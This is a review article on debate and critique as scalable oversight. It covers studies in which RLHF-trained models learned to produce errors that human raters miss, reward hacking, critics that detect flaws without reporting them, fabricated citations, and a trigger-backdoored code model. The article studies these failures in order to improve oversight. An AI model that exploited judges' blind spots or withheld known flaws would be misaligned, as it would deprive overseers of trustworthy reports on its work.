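# Debate and critique as AI oversight: whether they catch misleading errors, and what large-scale use would require

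## What debate and critique are, and what counts as a misleading error

Scalable oversight methods let a weaker judge supervise an AI system whose work the judge could not reliably check alone. The judge is the person or model that decides whether an output is acceptable. Critique and debate are two such methods. In critique, a model called the critic describes the flaws in an output in writing, and the judge reads this before deciding. In debate, AI systems argue against each other about a question or an output, and the judge decides which side is right.

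A judge's decisions matter both when someone has to accept or reject a finished piece of work and when a model is being trained. Developers tune most chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people rate well. When another model does the rating, the method is called RLAIF. Mistakenly approving a bad output at the point of use lets that one output through, but the same mistake in training teaches the model to produce more like it.

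### Why human checking falls short

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists several ways in which human raters fail. The most obvious is lack of time and attention, which gets worse when the employer pays per example. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that when OpenAI asked contractors with a median of five years' Python experience to review model-written code, the median review took around fifty minutes, a pace of nine or ten answers per working day. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), AI-assisted programmers now propose code changes faster than their colleagues can review them.

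Raters may also see only part of what happened. Casper and colleagues describe a robot hand trained on people's ratings of flat images. It was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the raters' viewpoint and the object, which looked like grasping to them.

More time or a better camera would help with those problems. Casper and colleagues class two others as fundamental to RLHF. The first is that some work is too hard for raters to evaluate even with full information and no deadline. People given unlimited time to check summaries, for example, have missed over half of the critical errors. The second is that raters can be fooled, so rewarding a model for their approval can reward it for misleading them.

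### One program, reviewed two ways

McAleese and colleagues illustrate critique with a small programming task. The user wants a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory `/safedir`. A cut-down version of a typical wrong answer looks like this:

```python
def open_safe(path):
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
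        raise PermissionError(path)
    return open(full)
```

A reviewer in a hurry might try three paths and find no problem. The function correctly opens `/safedir/notes.txt` and refuses `/etc/passwd`. It also refuses `/safedir/../etc/passwd`, an old trick for getting out of a directory, because `abspath` first reduces that path to `/etc/passwd`. But the function will also open `/safedir_private/keys.txt`, which is in a different directory, because `startswith` only checks whether the path begins with the characters `/safedir`.

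For a critique, the critic receives the task and the program, quotes the suspect line and attaches a comment to it. OpenAI's critic, a GPT-4-class model trained to write such comments, objected to `startswith()`, said that users could get around it with similarly named directories or symbolic links (files that redirect to other files), and recommended Python's `commonpath` function instead. The judge then only has to test the claimed flaw instead of searching for one, and can do so here with a single line at a Python prompt. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, base the method on the premise that verifying a bug is easier than finding it.

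The judge still has to check what the critic says. The recommended fix, `commonpath`, compares whole directory names, so it handles `/safedir_private`, but it doesn't handle symbolic links unless the program resolves them first. A judge who accepted the fix without checking it would pass a program that is still wrong. Critics also raise false alarms. One might claim that paths containing `..` get past the check, which is untrue here but sounds like something an experienced reviewer would say.

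Debate adds an opponent who can reply. In the original proposal, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's win is the other's loss.

Suppose the question is whether `open_safe` refuses every file outside `/safedir`. The defender answers yes, and explains that `abspath` removes every `..`, so no path can use `..` to get out. That is true, but it doesn't show that the function refuses every outside file. The challenger answers no, and names `/safedir_private/keys.txt`. The defender might reply that no such directory exists on this server, and the challenger that the task forbids all outside files, whether or not they exist today. The judge then only has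 to decide whether `/safedir_private/keys.txt` begins with `/safedir`, which doesn't require knowing much about file systems. If the challenger had instead falsely claimed that a path containing `..` could get out, the defender could have told the judge to run that path and see the function refuse it. A plain critique has no defender to rebut false claims. However, debate gives the judge more to read and adds a second party with a reason to be persuasive.

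Many recent experiments fall between debate and critique. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a proposer-critic debate, in which one model produces an answer and argues for it, and a critic chooses whether to agree or disagree.

### Three kinds of error

The `startswith` mistake could have come about in different ways, and what a reviewer can expect from the next program depends on which.

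An error in a model's code could be an ordinary slip. Programmers make such mistakes too, and a model that has learned from their code will sometimes repeat them. Some of these slips are glaring and others are subtle, and nothing has selected them for being hard to notice.

The error could also have survived because training rewarded whatever the judge passed. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that people checking programs tend to write a couple of simple tests with simple inputs. A model trained on such verdicts would stop writing programs that fail on `/etc/passwd`, because those lose reward, but it could keep writing programs that fail only on `/safedir_private`, because those still pass. After enough rounds, the remaining errors are mostly ones this judge does not catch. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Researchers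 call it reward hacking when a model in training gains reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect that optimising AI-written research for human approval will likewise concentrate mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to notice, even if no model is scheming.

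A person or a model can also put a misleading error in an answer on purpose. The worry is that a future model with a hidden aim might do this. Researchers can't produce such a model on demand, so they mostly use substitutes. Saunders and colleagues had people write deliberately misleading summaries. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert bugs into working answers, and asked them to check that a critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

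A misleading error is an error, intentional or not, in an output that looks right to the judge. An accidental error can happen to be misleading. Errors that training has selected and errors made on purpose are generally misleading, because both processes favor errors the judge will miss.

Misleading errors are also hard to collect. McAleese and colleagues tested their critics on inserted bugs and on bugs that a human rater had already caught in ordinary use. The inserted bugs were harder to spot, but they were not a model's natural mistakes. The natural bugs were easier because a person had already found them. Neither set includes natural errors that every rater missed, which are the ones that training on ratings would preserve. Wen and colleagues complained in 2024 that most work on helping human judges, except that of Saunders and colleagues, had not tested its methods on subtle, misleading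 errors.

### What to measure

Average accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is a poor measure of whether a judge catches misleading errors. If a model writes 1,000 programs and 950 are right, a judge who passes everything scores 95%. If a better judge catches simple slips in 40 of the 50 wrong programs but always misses the misleading errors in the other 10, it scores 99% without catching any misleading errors. Training the model on this judge's verdicts will make the slips rarer but not the misleading errors.

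So the most important figure is the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that the judge passes. (Many papers call this the false positive rate.) The judge that passes everything has a rate of 100%, and the better judge has a rate of 20%. Even 20% makes the better judge look more reliable than it is, because the rate depends on which errors the experimenters included. Averages can also hide improvements. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, showed some participants arguments for both possible answers to a question. This brought no overall advantage, but it did improve accuracy on the questions that the AI model had got wrong.

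The false alarm rate measures how often the opposite mistake occurs, when a judge or critic reports a flaw that does not exist. For a judge, it is the share of correct outputs rejected. For a critic, researchers more often count the share of critiques that contain an invented problem, so figures from different experiments are not always comparable. McAleese and colleagues also distinguish invented bugs from nitpicks, which are real but trivial. Elasky and colleagues consider false acceptance the worse mistake in training, because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas wrongly rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward. A busy human reviewer might disagree, because every false alarm takes time to dismiss, and people will soon stop reading critiques from a critic that raises many.

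Some experiments combine both kinds of mistake into one number. Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect outputs and averages the two, so a judge that always gives the same verdict scores low. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. They treat a fall in this coefficient during training as the sign of reward hacking.

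One more measure says how far a method gets towards the best available result. Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study of strong models trained on a weaker model's labels. There the baseline was the weak model's own performance, and the ceiling was that of the strong model trained on correct labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the formula, which in general terms is:

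share of the performance gap recovered = (method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

A score of zero means the method adds nothing, and a score of one means it reaches the ceiling. The score is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how wide the gap was. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, recovering 45% of the gap raised accuracy by about two percentage points.

### Sandwiching

All of these measures need ground truth, a label of what is correct that does not come from the method under test. Yet scalable oversight is for cases where nobody has such a label. Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this, called sandwiching, in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned it into an experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The researcher picks a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get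 reliable answers with the model's help, and the experts' only role is to mark the results at the end. The non-experts are in roughly the position everyone would be in with a model beyond human skill, except that experts can check their answers afterwards.

Bowman and colleagues simplified further by using multiple-choice questions with known answers. One set came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in specialist subjects. The other came from QuALITY, which asks about short stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, too little time to read the story. They could chat with a language model however they liked. Average accuracy was as follows.

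| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either people or the model alone. They closed 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on MMLU, and 63% on QuALITY. They closed less of the gap between the model's best performance alone and the experts, 40% on MMLU and 37% on QuALITY. The second baseline seems fairer for oversight, because a judge could match the model just by copying its answers, without providing any oversight.

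The study was small, with results from four participants per task and 100 questions per condition. The researchers had dropped a fifth person from each group for doing too well unaided, and participants learned the right answer after every question, which a real overseer would not. More worryingly, access to the model raised participants' average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%, and when their pooled vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Some had accepted false claims because the model made them sound plausible. Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the data and concluded that part of the gain probably came from knowledge that the participants had and the model lacked.

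### Consultancy, and two kinds of advantage

The usual baseline for debate is consultancy, which Julian Michael and colleagues introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). One AI (or, in that study, one person) argues for one answer, and the judge questions it and decides. The experimenters assign the answer, which is wrong half the time. In his 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael calls this a stand-in for RLHF. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that it also resembles everyday use, where a person has one model's answer and must decide whether to believe it. A consultant defending `open_safe` would talk about `abspath`, and the judge would have to think of `/safedir_private` without help.

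But assigning the wrong answer half the time makes consultancy easy to beat, because a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. In open consultancy the AI chooses its own answer, so the same judge scores whatever the AI scores, which is 75% on the questions that Recchia and colleagues used. Elasky and colleagues prefer the open version for this reason. A win over assigned consultancy shows that an opponent helps against an advocate who is often wrong, but it does not show that debate beats simply believing a good model's answer.

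Experiments also differ in what the debaters have that the judge lacks. With an information gap, the debaters can read material that the judge cannot. In most QuALITY debates, the judge sees only the passages of the story that the debaters quote. This set-up is convenient because the experimenter controls exactly what the judge is missing. In 2018, when few AI systems outperformed people at any suitable task, Irving and colleagues recommended replacing a debater that "thinks better" than the judge with one that "knows more". But quotation can close the gap. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* points out that if a debate runs long enough, the debaters will have quoted the entire story, and the judge can ignore the arguments and read it.

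In a capability gap, the judge can see the task and the whole program but lacks the skill to tell whether the program works. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses this setup, with a strong model as debater and either weaker models or people without the relevant expertise as judges. Quoting more of the program does not help such a judge, who needs someone to break the problem into steps small enough to check. For `open_safe`, the information-gap version would hide the code and let the debaters quote lines from it, while the capability-gap version would show all five lines to someone who does not know what `startswith` does. Success with an information gap suggests that debaters can bring out evidence, but it is a weaker sign that they can make up for a judge's lack of skill, which is the problem that more capable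 AI systems pose.

### The hope behind debate

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They add that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

It might hold because a refutation can be much shorter than the case for the truth. They give the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose one debater gives the wrong number of primes below a million. The opponent asks for the count in each half of the range. The two counts must add up to the total, so at least one of them is also wrong, and the opponent says which. After about twenty halvings, the dispute is about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge thus settles the question with some addition and one easy test, instead of a million tests.

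The general version comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. The judge can be any procedure that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means that its running time stays manageable as questions get longer. A judge working alone can solve the problems in the class P. A judge who is given a solution to check can handle those in NP. With two debaters who play perfectly, over a number of turns that may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the same judge can decide everything in PSPACE, which contains P and NP and which most theorists believe is far larger. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy. The theorem assumes perfect play and a judge who applies the procedure without error, and people don't meet these assumptions.

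Their one experiment with trained systems used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, one honest and one lying debater saw the whole image and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest debater won on 88.9% of images when the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance. Without that rule it won on 74.4%, since the liar could adapt its claim to the pixels already revealed. The experiment tested an information gap under favorable conditions, because neither debater could lie about a pixel.

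The same paper lists ways in which the hope could fail. Judges may favour what they already believe. They may be unable to follow the refutation, or to weigh many pieces of weak evidence when a debate pursues only one line of argument. If one debater is much stronger than the other, its lies may go unanswered. Training may also cycle between honesty and lying, because once both debaters are honest, they have no lies to expose and lose the habit of exposing them, which makes lying a winning strategy again. Researchers later raised a concern that is not on the 2018 list, the obfuscated argument, which has a flaw that neither the judge nor an honest opponent can feasibly find.

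Experiments can test the hypothesis that lies are harder to defend than to refute. If it is true, a judge should accept fewer wrong answers as the debaters on both sides get better at winning. If it fails for some kind of question, more skilful debaters will leave the judge's accuracy on those questions unchanged or lower.

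## Models trained on human approval learn to make errors harder to spot

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training on human approval produces misleading errors without anyone asking for them. They had people judge a model's work from before and after RLHF.

### The experiment

In the reading task, the model received a question about a QuALITY story and two possible answers, chose one and argued for it. Evaluators saw the story and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The correct answers came from several readers who had no time limit. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python solution to a problem from APPS, a collection of hard algorithmic exercises. Evaluators had ten minutes, and could write tests and run the program. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem (34 tests on average).

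The readers were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The programmers were ten students with Python experience. Each task used 250 questions, and evaluators did not know which version of the model they were judging. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

RLHF needs more ratings than people can supply, so developers usually train on a substitute for the human rater. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, which are trained to predict human ratings. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions, and the general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots' replies. They had too little data to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple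 tests per program in a pilot. The imitation was fairly good, with a correlation of 0.59 between its verdicts and a person's, compared with 0.63 between two people's.

### Approval rose and correctness did not

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| True correctness (points) | little change | −1.8 | little change |
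| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading task with either reward, and by 18 on programming. After the model was trained on the reading task, evaluators accepted about two-thirds of its wrong answers. They also became more confident in their judgments, and more often had full confidence in a wrong answer.

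Both versions of the model invented evidence for their answers to reading questions. The earlier version's evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and its arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. The version trained on human approval gave more coherent arguments. On programming problems, the trained version's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators stopped trying to follow the code and relied on tests. Wrong programs from the earlier version typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Those from the trained version could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, although training had never used those tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full APPS tests for its problem, while the earlier version's program, whose errors were easier to find, passed 58.3%.

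### Why the surviving errors are harder

In the earlier example, 1,000 programs contain 40 slips, which the judge catches, and 10 misleading errors, which it misses. A model in training can eliminate a slip by writing either a correct program or one with an error that this judge misses. Suppose 30 of the 40 slips disappear.

| | Right | Slips | Misleading errors | Approved | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
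| Before training | 950 | 40 | 10 | 960 | 20% |
| After, if slips become correct programs | 980 | 10 | 10 | 990 | 50% |
| After, if slips become misleading errors | 950 | 10 | 40 | 990 | 80% |

The judge approves 990 programs in both outcomes, so the reward is the same. Even in the good outcome, where the model has improved, false acceptance rises from 20% to 50%, simply because most of the errors that were easy to catch are gone.

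Wen and colleagues calculated false acceptance only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. If training had only turned slips into correct answers, the errors on these questions would have been unchanged, and the judge would have accepted the same share of them. The share rose, which means that the errors themselves became more convincing.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out the general condition. RLVR is reinforcement learning in which automatic checks, such as tests, give the reward, but the mathematics applies to any fixed judge that never rejects correct work. Let p be the share of outputs that the judge approves, and q the share of approved outputs that are wrong. The share of outputs that are correct is then p(1 − q). Training pushes p up and does nothing to hold q down. Correctness falls whenever

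p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

The left side is the correctness lost as errors make up a larger share of the approved outputs, and the right side is the correctness gained as more outputs are approved. In the last row of the table, p has risen from 0.96 to 0.99 and q from about 1% to 4%, and the two effects cancel out.

Real judges catch most kinds of error some of the time, so Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives each error its own chance of getting past a check. If half of a model's errors have a 10% chance and the other half a 90% chance, one check passes half of all the errors. Nine in ten of those are the harder-to-catch kind, so a second check of the same type passes 82% of them. Adding reviewers with the same blind spots therefore helps less than one might expect. In Han's main numerical example, half of all answers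 are right, each check misses 30% of errors on average, and the checks tend to miss the same ones. If the checks were independent, 99.8% of the answers that pass five of them would be right, but because their misses overlap, the figure is 95.3%.

Han's checks only filter finished answers, but training on human approval applies the same filter repeatedly and changes what the model writes next.

### Was the set-up representative?

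Wen and colleagues gave evaluators only ten minutes to judge each program, while OpenAI's contractors took a median of around fifty. With more time, the evaluators would probably have accepted fewer incorrect programs from both versions of the model. The study did not vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill, so it is unclear whether the gap between the versions would also have narrowed.

In other ways their evaluators were probably better than typical raters. The researchers had hired 45 readers and 20 programmers, and dropped those who did careless work or agreed with the model blindly in a trial round. Over 70% of the readers and 90% of the programmers made more mistakes on the trained version's work, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. Laziness doesn't explain it either, since programmers spent slightly longer on the trained version's programs (558 seconds against 540)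 and wrote slightly more tests for them. But with only ten programmers, the increase in their mistakes barely reaches statistical significance (p = 0.049).

The reward for the reading task is a bigger problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that neither reward model was given the stories. The model in training received only the first 482 tokens (word fragments) of stories that average about 5,000. When the researchers had GPT-4o check whether the shortened stories contained enough information to settle the question, it classified about 86 to 88% of cases as insufficient. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could not have identified a correct answer. Accuracy on the two-option questions was about 52% before training and 50% after,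 roughly what guessing would give.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the set-up for the general reward. They gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and asked for reasoning before the answer. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore did not fully explain the earlier fall in accuracy.

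*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that withholding the story imitates raters who have no time to read it, and that popular training software commonly cuts long texts. The first point is a fair reason to withhold the story from the reward model, although their own evaluators did have it. It does not explain why the model being trained should also lack the story. The reading result seems to show what happens when the reward carries almost no information about correctness, and the size of the effect is probably not a guide to a well-built training process. In a control experiment that fits this interpretation, Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, and correctness went up while false acceptance rose far less.

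Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, though. Their repaired model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody measured how often people would accept those wrong answers. A model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become harder to spot, as the example above shows.

The criticism also applies less to the programming result. The set-up cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. They also accept the general claim that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in production systems, through training on feedback from users rather than paid raters.

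### Later evidence

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) is the closest follow-up to the programming task, and its results are less worrying. Zhang trained small models, of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 250 short Python tasks. One copy of each model earned reward for passing the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and another for passing around 105 extra tests per task. In the main model family, about 48% of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones were truly wrong, and most of the rest reflected quirks of the tests. But these wrong programs did not become more common over 400 steps of training, and the untrained models already wrote the same ones. On new tasks, the copy trained on the original tests scored only 0.2 percentage points lower than the copy trained on the extra tests. Zhang's models resemble the row of the earlier table in which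 slips become correct programs, since training left the misleading errors in place but did not create more. The models were small, the training was short, and the tasks were much easier than those in APPS, so larger models might behave differently.

Fake citations also look right to anyone who doesn't check them. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared openly available models at several stages of training on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The fabrication rate was 4.8% in the base models and 56.7% after the later stages, which include instruction tuning and training on preferences. Asking for sources raised the rate sharply in the later versions but not in most of the base ones. Naboulsi concludes that reward is possibly the cause but that this is not proven, because a model that has simply learned to follow instructions will also produce citations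 on request. The study also predicted that fabrication would rise most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but it did not.

Errors can become harder to spot for reasons other than training on approval. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that models acting as checkers reject fewer wrong answers from stronger models. Weak models tend to contradict themselves, while strong models often build a consistent argument on an early mistake. This can't explain Wen and colleagues' result, because their model did not get better at the task. But it does suggest that checkers would accept more wrong answers with each new generation of models, even if training on approval had no effect. Explanations may add to the problem. In the user study *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw a model's reasoning or explanation accepted more of its answers,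 including wrong ones.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports the same effect as Wen and colleagues, but with a model as the judge. None of these later studies had people judge a model's work before and after training, so the main evidence that current models mislead human raters in this way is still a 2024 experiment with seven-billion-parameter models.

### What this means for testing oversight

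A method that catches random errors may still miss errors that training has selected. Suppose a critic flags 90% of slips and 10% of misleading errors. It flags 37 (74%) of the 50 wrong programs from before training, but only 13 (26%) of the 50 in the table's last row. Even the 74% overstates how much the critic helps, because this judge rejects every slip unaided, and only one of the 37 flags points to an error the judge would have missed.

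Wen and colleagues found a similar failure in a method for detecting flawed code. Earlier researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed code when its prompt contained a trigger. They then built a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity, to recognize that code. The probe scored 99.3% on a scale where guessing gives 50%. A similar probe did little better than guessing on the wrong programs from Wen and colleagues' trained model. The two models differ in more than how their errors arose, but the high score on planted flaws did not predict performance on errors shaped by training on human approval.

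The training record will not reveal the problem either if the judge's verdicts are its only information about correctness. Moya and colleagues prove that such a record looks the same whether every approved output is right or some are wrong, so any alarm based on it must go off equally often in both cases. In their experiments, it helped to audit some approved outputs to establish whether they were actually correct. Han adds that a checker must be tested on the model's own errors, because it can be excellent at catching synthetic errors and still share blind spots with the model.

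Even a good result on selected errors can become outdated. If developers add a critic and then train on the assisted judge's verdicts, training will begin to favor errors that both the judge and the critic miss. The developers will then need to collect a new set of errors and test again.

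## Model-written critiques of summaries and code

OpenAI ran two of the main experiments on critique, one with summaries in 2022 and one with code in 2024. In both, people planted errors that were hard to notice and described each one, so the researchers could check whether a reviewer had found it.

### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues trained a language model to summarize one aspect of a text, judge whether a summary had flaws, and describe a flaw. The model learned all three tasks by imitating human-written examples. In one example, the text is a story about a quiet king called Steve, and the summary places it in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game.

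The researchers then tested whether such critiques help people find flaws. They used texts of roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words and collected three summaries for each question. The model wrote one, and a person wrote the other two, one honestly and one with a flaw meant to be hard to detect. For each summary, one reviewer worked alone and another saw eight critiques by the model. Both listed every flaw they could find, with no time limit, and the second reviewer could adopt any critique by clicking on it.

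Reviewers who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws and took little extra time. They found flaws in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for reviewers without critiques. The biggest increase was in minor flaws, but the number of serious ones rose too.

Someone who sees eight objections may accept some bad ones, so these figures alone don't show that the critiques made people better reviewers. The deliberately misleading summaries are a better test. Reviewers working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time, and those with critiques found it 45% of the time (each with a standard error of about 5 points). The people who had written the misleading summaries also judged the reviewers' objections. They accepted 73% as valid from reviewers working alone and 71% from those with critiques, so the critiques don't seem to have made reviewers much more gullible. But even with eight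 critiques, reviewers missed the planted flaw more than half the time, on a task that takes people only about ten minutes.

Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. That is encouraging, because a critic has to keep up with the model whose work it reviews. However, Saunders and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning and did not know whether the trend would hold if they did. Wen and colleagues' experiment suggests that this kind of training makes errors harder to find.

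### Flaws a model detects but does not report

A critic is less useful if it can tell that an answer is bad but can't explain why. Saunders and colleagues looked for this problem by comparing three abilities on one scale. The model writes two answers to the same question, and the researchers choose between them in different ways:

- **Generation.** They take either answer, which shows how good the model's work is on average.
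- **Discrimination.** They take the answer that the model considers less likely to contain a flaw.
- **Critique.** The model writes a critique of each answer, a person judges whether the critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the researchers take the answer with the less serious flaw.

The quantity of interest is the difference between the last two:

unreported knowledge ≈ quality of answers chosen by discrimination − quality of answers chosen by critique

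The model's bare verdicts picked out better summaries than its critiques did, and this gap did not shrink as models got larger. Results were mixed on four artificial tasks with automatic checking. Verdicts did better than critiques on a logic puzzle but worse on addition and reading-comprehension questions.

A model might detect a flaw without reporting it for several reasons. Some judgments are hard to put into words, just as people can tell a cat from a dog in a photo without being able to say how. Training may also limit what the model reports. Saunders and colleagues note that a model trained only to imitate human critiques is unlikely to write one that no human reviewer would have written. A future model might also withhold a flaw on purpose, though this experiment did not test for that. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) mentions models that hide information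 as a reason to close the gap between what models detect and what they report.

Still, a positive difference doesn't prove that the model has found a specific flaw. It might predict one in response to the writing style of a contractor whose summaries are often poor. Critics also sometimes did better than verdicts in the later code experiment, where McAleese and colleagues trained models to classify whether someone had tampered with a program. Among the 10% of programs on which the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. The researchers tentatively concluded that such verdicts are a poor measure of a model's knowledge.

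### CriticGPT

For the code experiment, McAleese and colleagues used answers from ChatGPT's own training data and trained the critic, CriticGPT, with RLHF. Most of its training examples began with a contractor planting a bug. In one, a correct function returns a list of `n` empty lists:

```python
return [[] for _ in range(n)]    # original
return [[]] * n                  # after tampering
```

The second line looks tidier, but it makes `n` references to a single list, so changing one changes them all. The contractor described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review, then compared several critiques of the program. They rated each critique's overall quality and whether it caught the planted bug, missed anything serious, invented a problem or included a nitpick. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to score well on that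 reward model.

The planted bugs made the ratings more reliable. Contractors often disagreed about which critique of ordinary bad code was better, but they agreed more when they had a known bug to look for. Critics trained without any planted bugs did much worse.

Longer critiques catch more bugs, but they also contain more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues manage this trade-off with a search procedure:

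1. Force the critic to begin a comment by quoting some part of the program, and sample four versions of what follows.
2. Keep the two versions that the reward model scores highest.
3. Make the critic continue each of them with another quoted passage, again in four versions, and repeat until there have been four rounds.
4. From the 28 critiques this produces, select the one with the highest value of *reward score + bonus × number of quoted passages*.

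A larger bonus favors longer, more thorough critiques that contain more false claims. Developers can change the bonus without retraining the critic. The researchers did not know which setting would be best for training a model, because finding out would have required a separate training run for each one.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. The contractors wrote fewer comments and sometimes did not know the relevant software library. They were the people OpenAI normally paid for this work, and McAleese and colleagues think some other people could surely beat the models.

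The advantage was smaller on natural bugs, which an earlier rater had already caught. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to a contractor's 62.8% of the time, and preferred critiques by a contractor working with CriticGPT to those by a contractor alone 60.4% of the time. Contractors working with CriticGPT were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone but invented fewer problems, and contractors working alone invented the fewest. CriticGPT invented fewer than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still describe its rate as quite high. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), invented bugs sometimes led trainers to mislabel answers.

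### Two tests on errors that people had missed

Two smaller tests in the same paper are more relevant to misleading errors. In one, McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who checked "flawless" answers without critiques rated only 6% that poorly. This suggests that critics can find naturally occurring errors that a person has missed. However, the 24% figure covers only answers that the critic had objected to, and there was no independent ground truth to show whether critiques had led some reviewers to lower ratings without good reason.

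In the other test, which did have ground truth, critiques did not significantly help contractors pick the right solution to a hard programming-contest problem. The contractors saw two solutions, one of which passed all its tests, along with critiques of both, and had twenty minutes to choose without running any code. The researchers suspect the critiques didn't help because they had sampled many solutions to get each pair but only one critique per solution. They also used an early critic without the search procedure. Even so, this was the paper's only direct test of whether critiques help people correctly judge solutions that are hard to tell apart.

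McAleese and colleagues also did not test whether critiques lead to a better model after training. They assume that catching more bugs will improve the model, but warn that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own.

### What planted errors can stand for

Planting errors lets researchers count how many a critic misses. If nobody knows how many bugs a program has, a critic that finds three could have found all of them or only a tenth. Planted errors also let researchers compare critics fairly, since each is tested on the same errors. They are less useful for predicting how many of a model's own errors a critic will catch.

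Planted bugs are an imperfect test of a critic, partly because someone has to think of them. McAleese and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved their critic more on planted bugs than on natural ones, because the critic learned not to report kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A test using only planted bugs would not have revealed this weakness.

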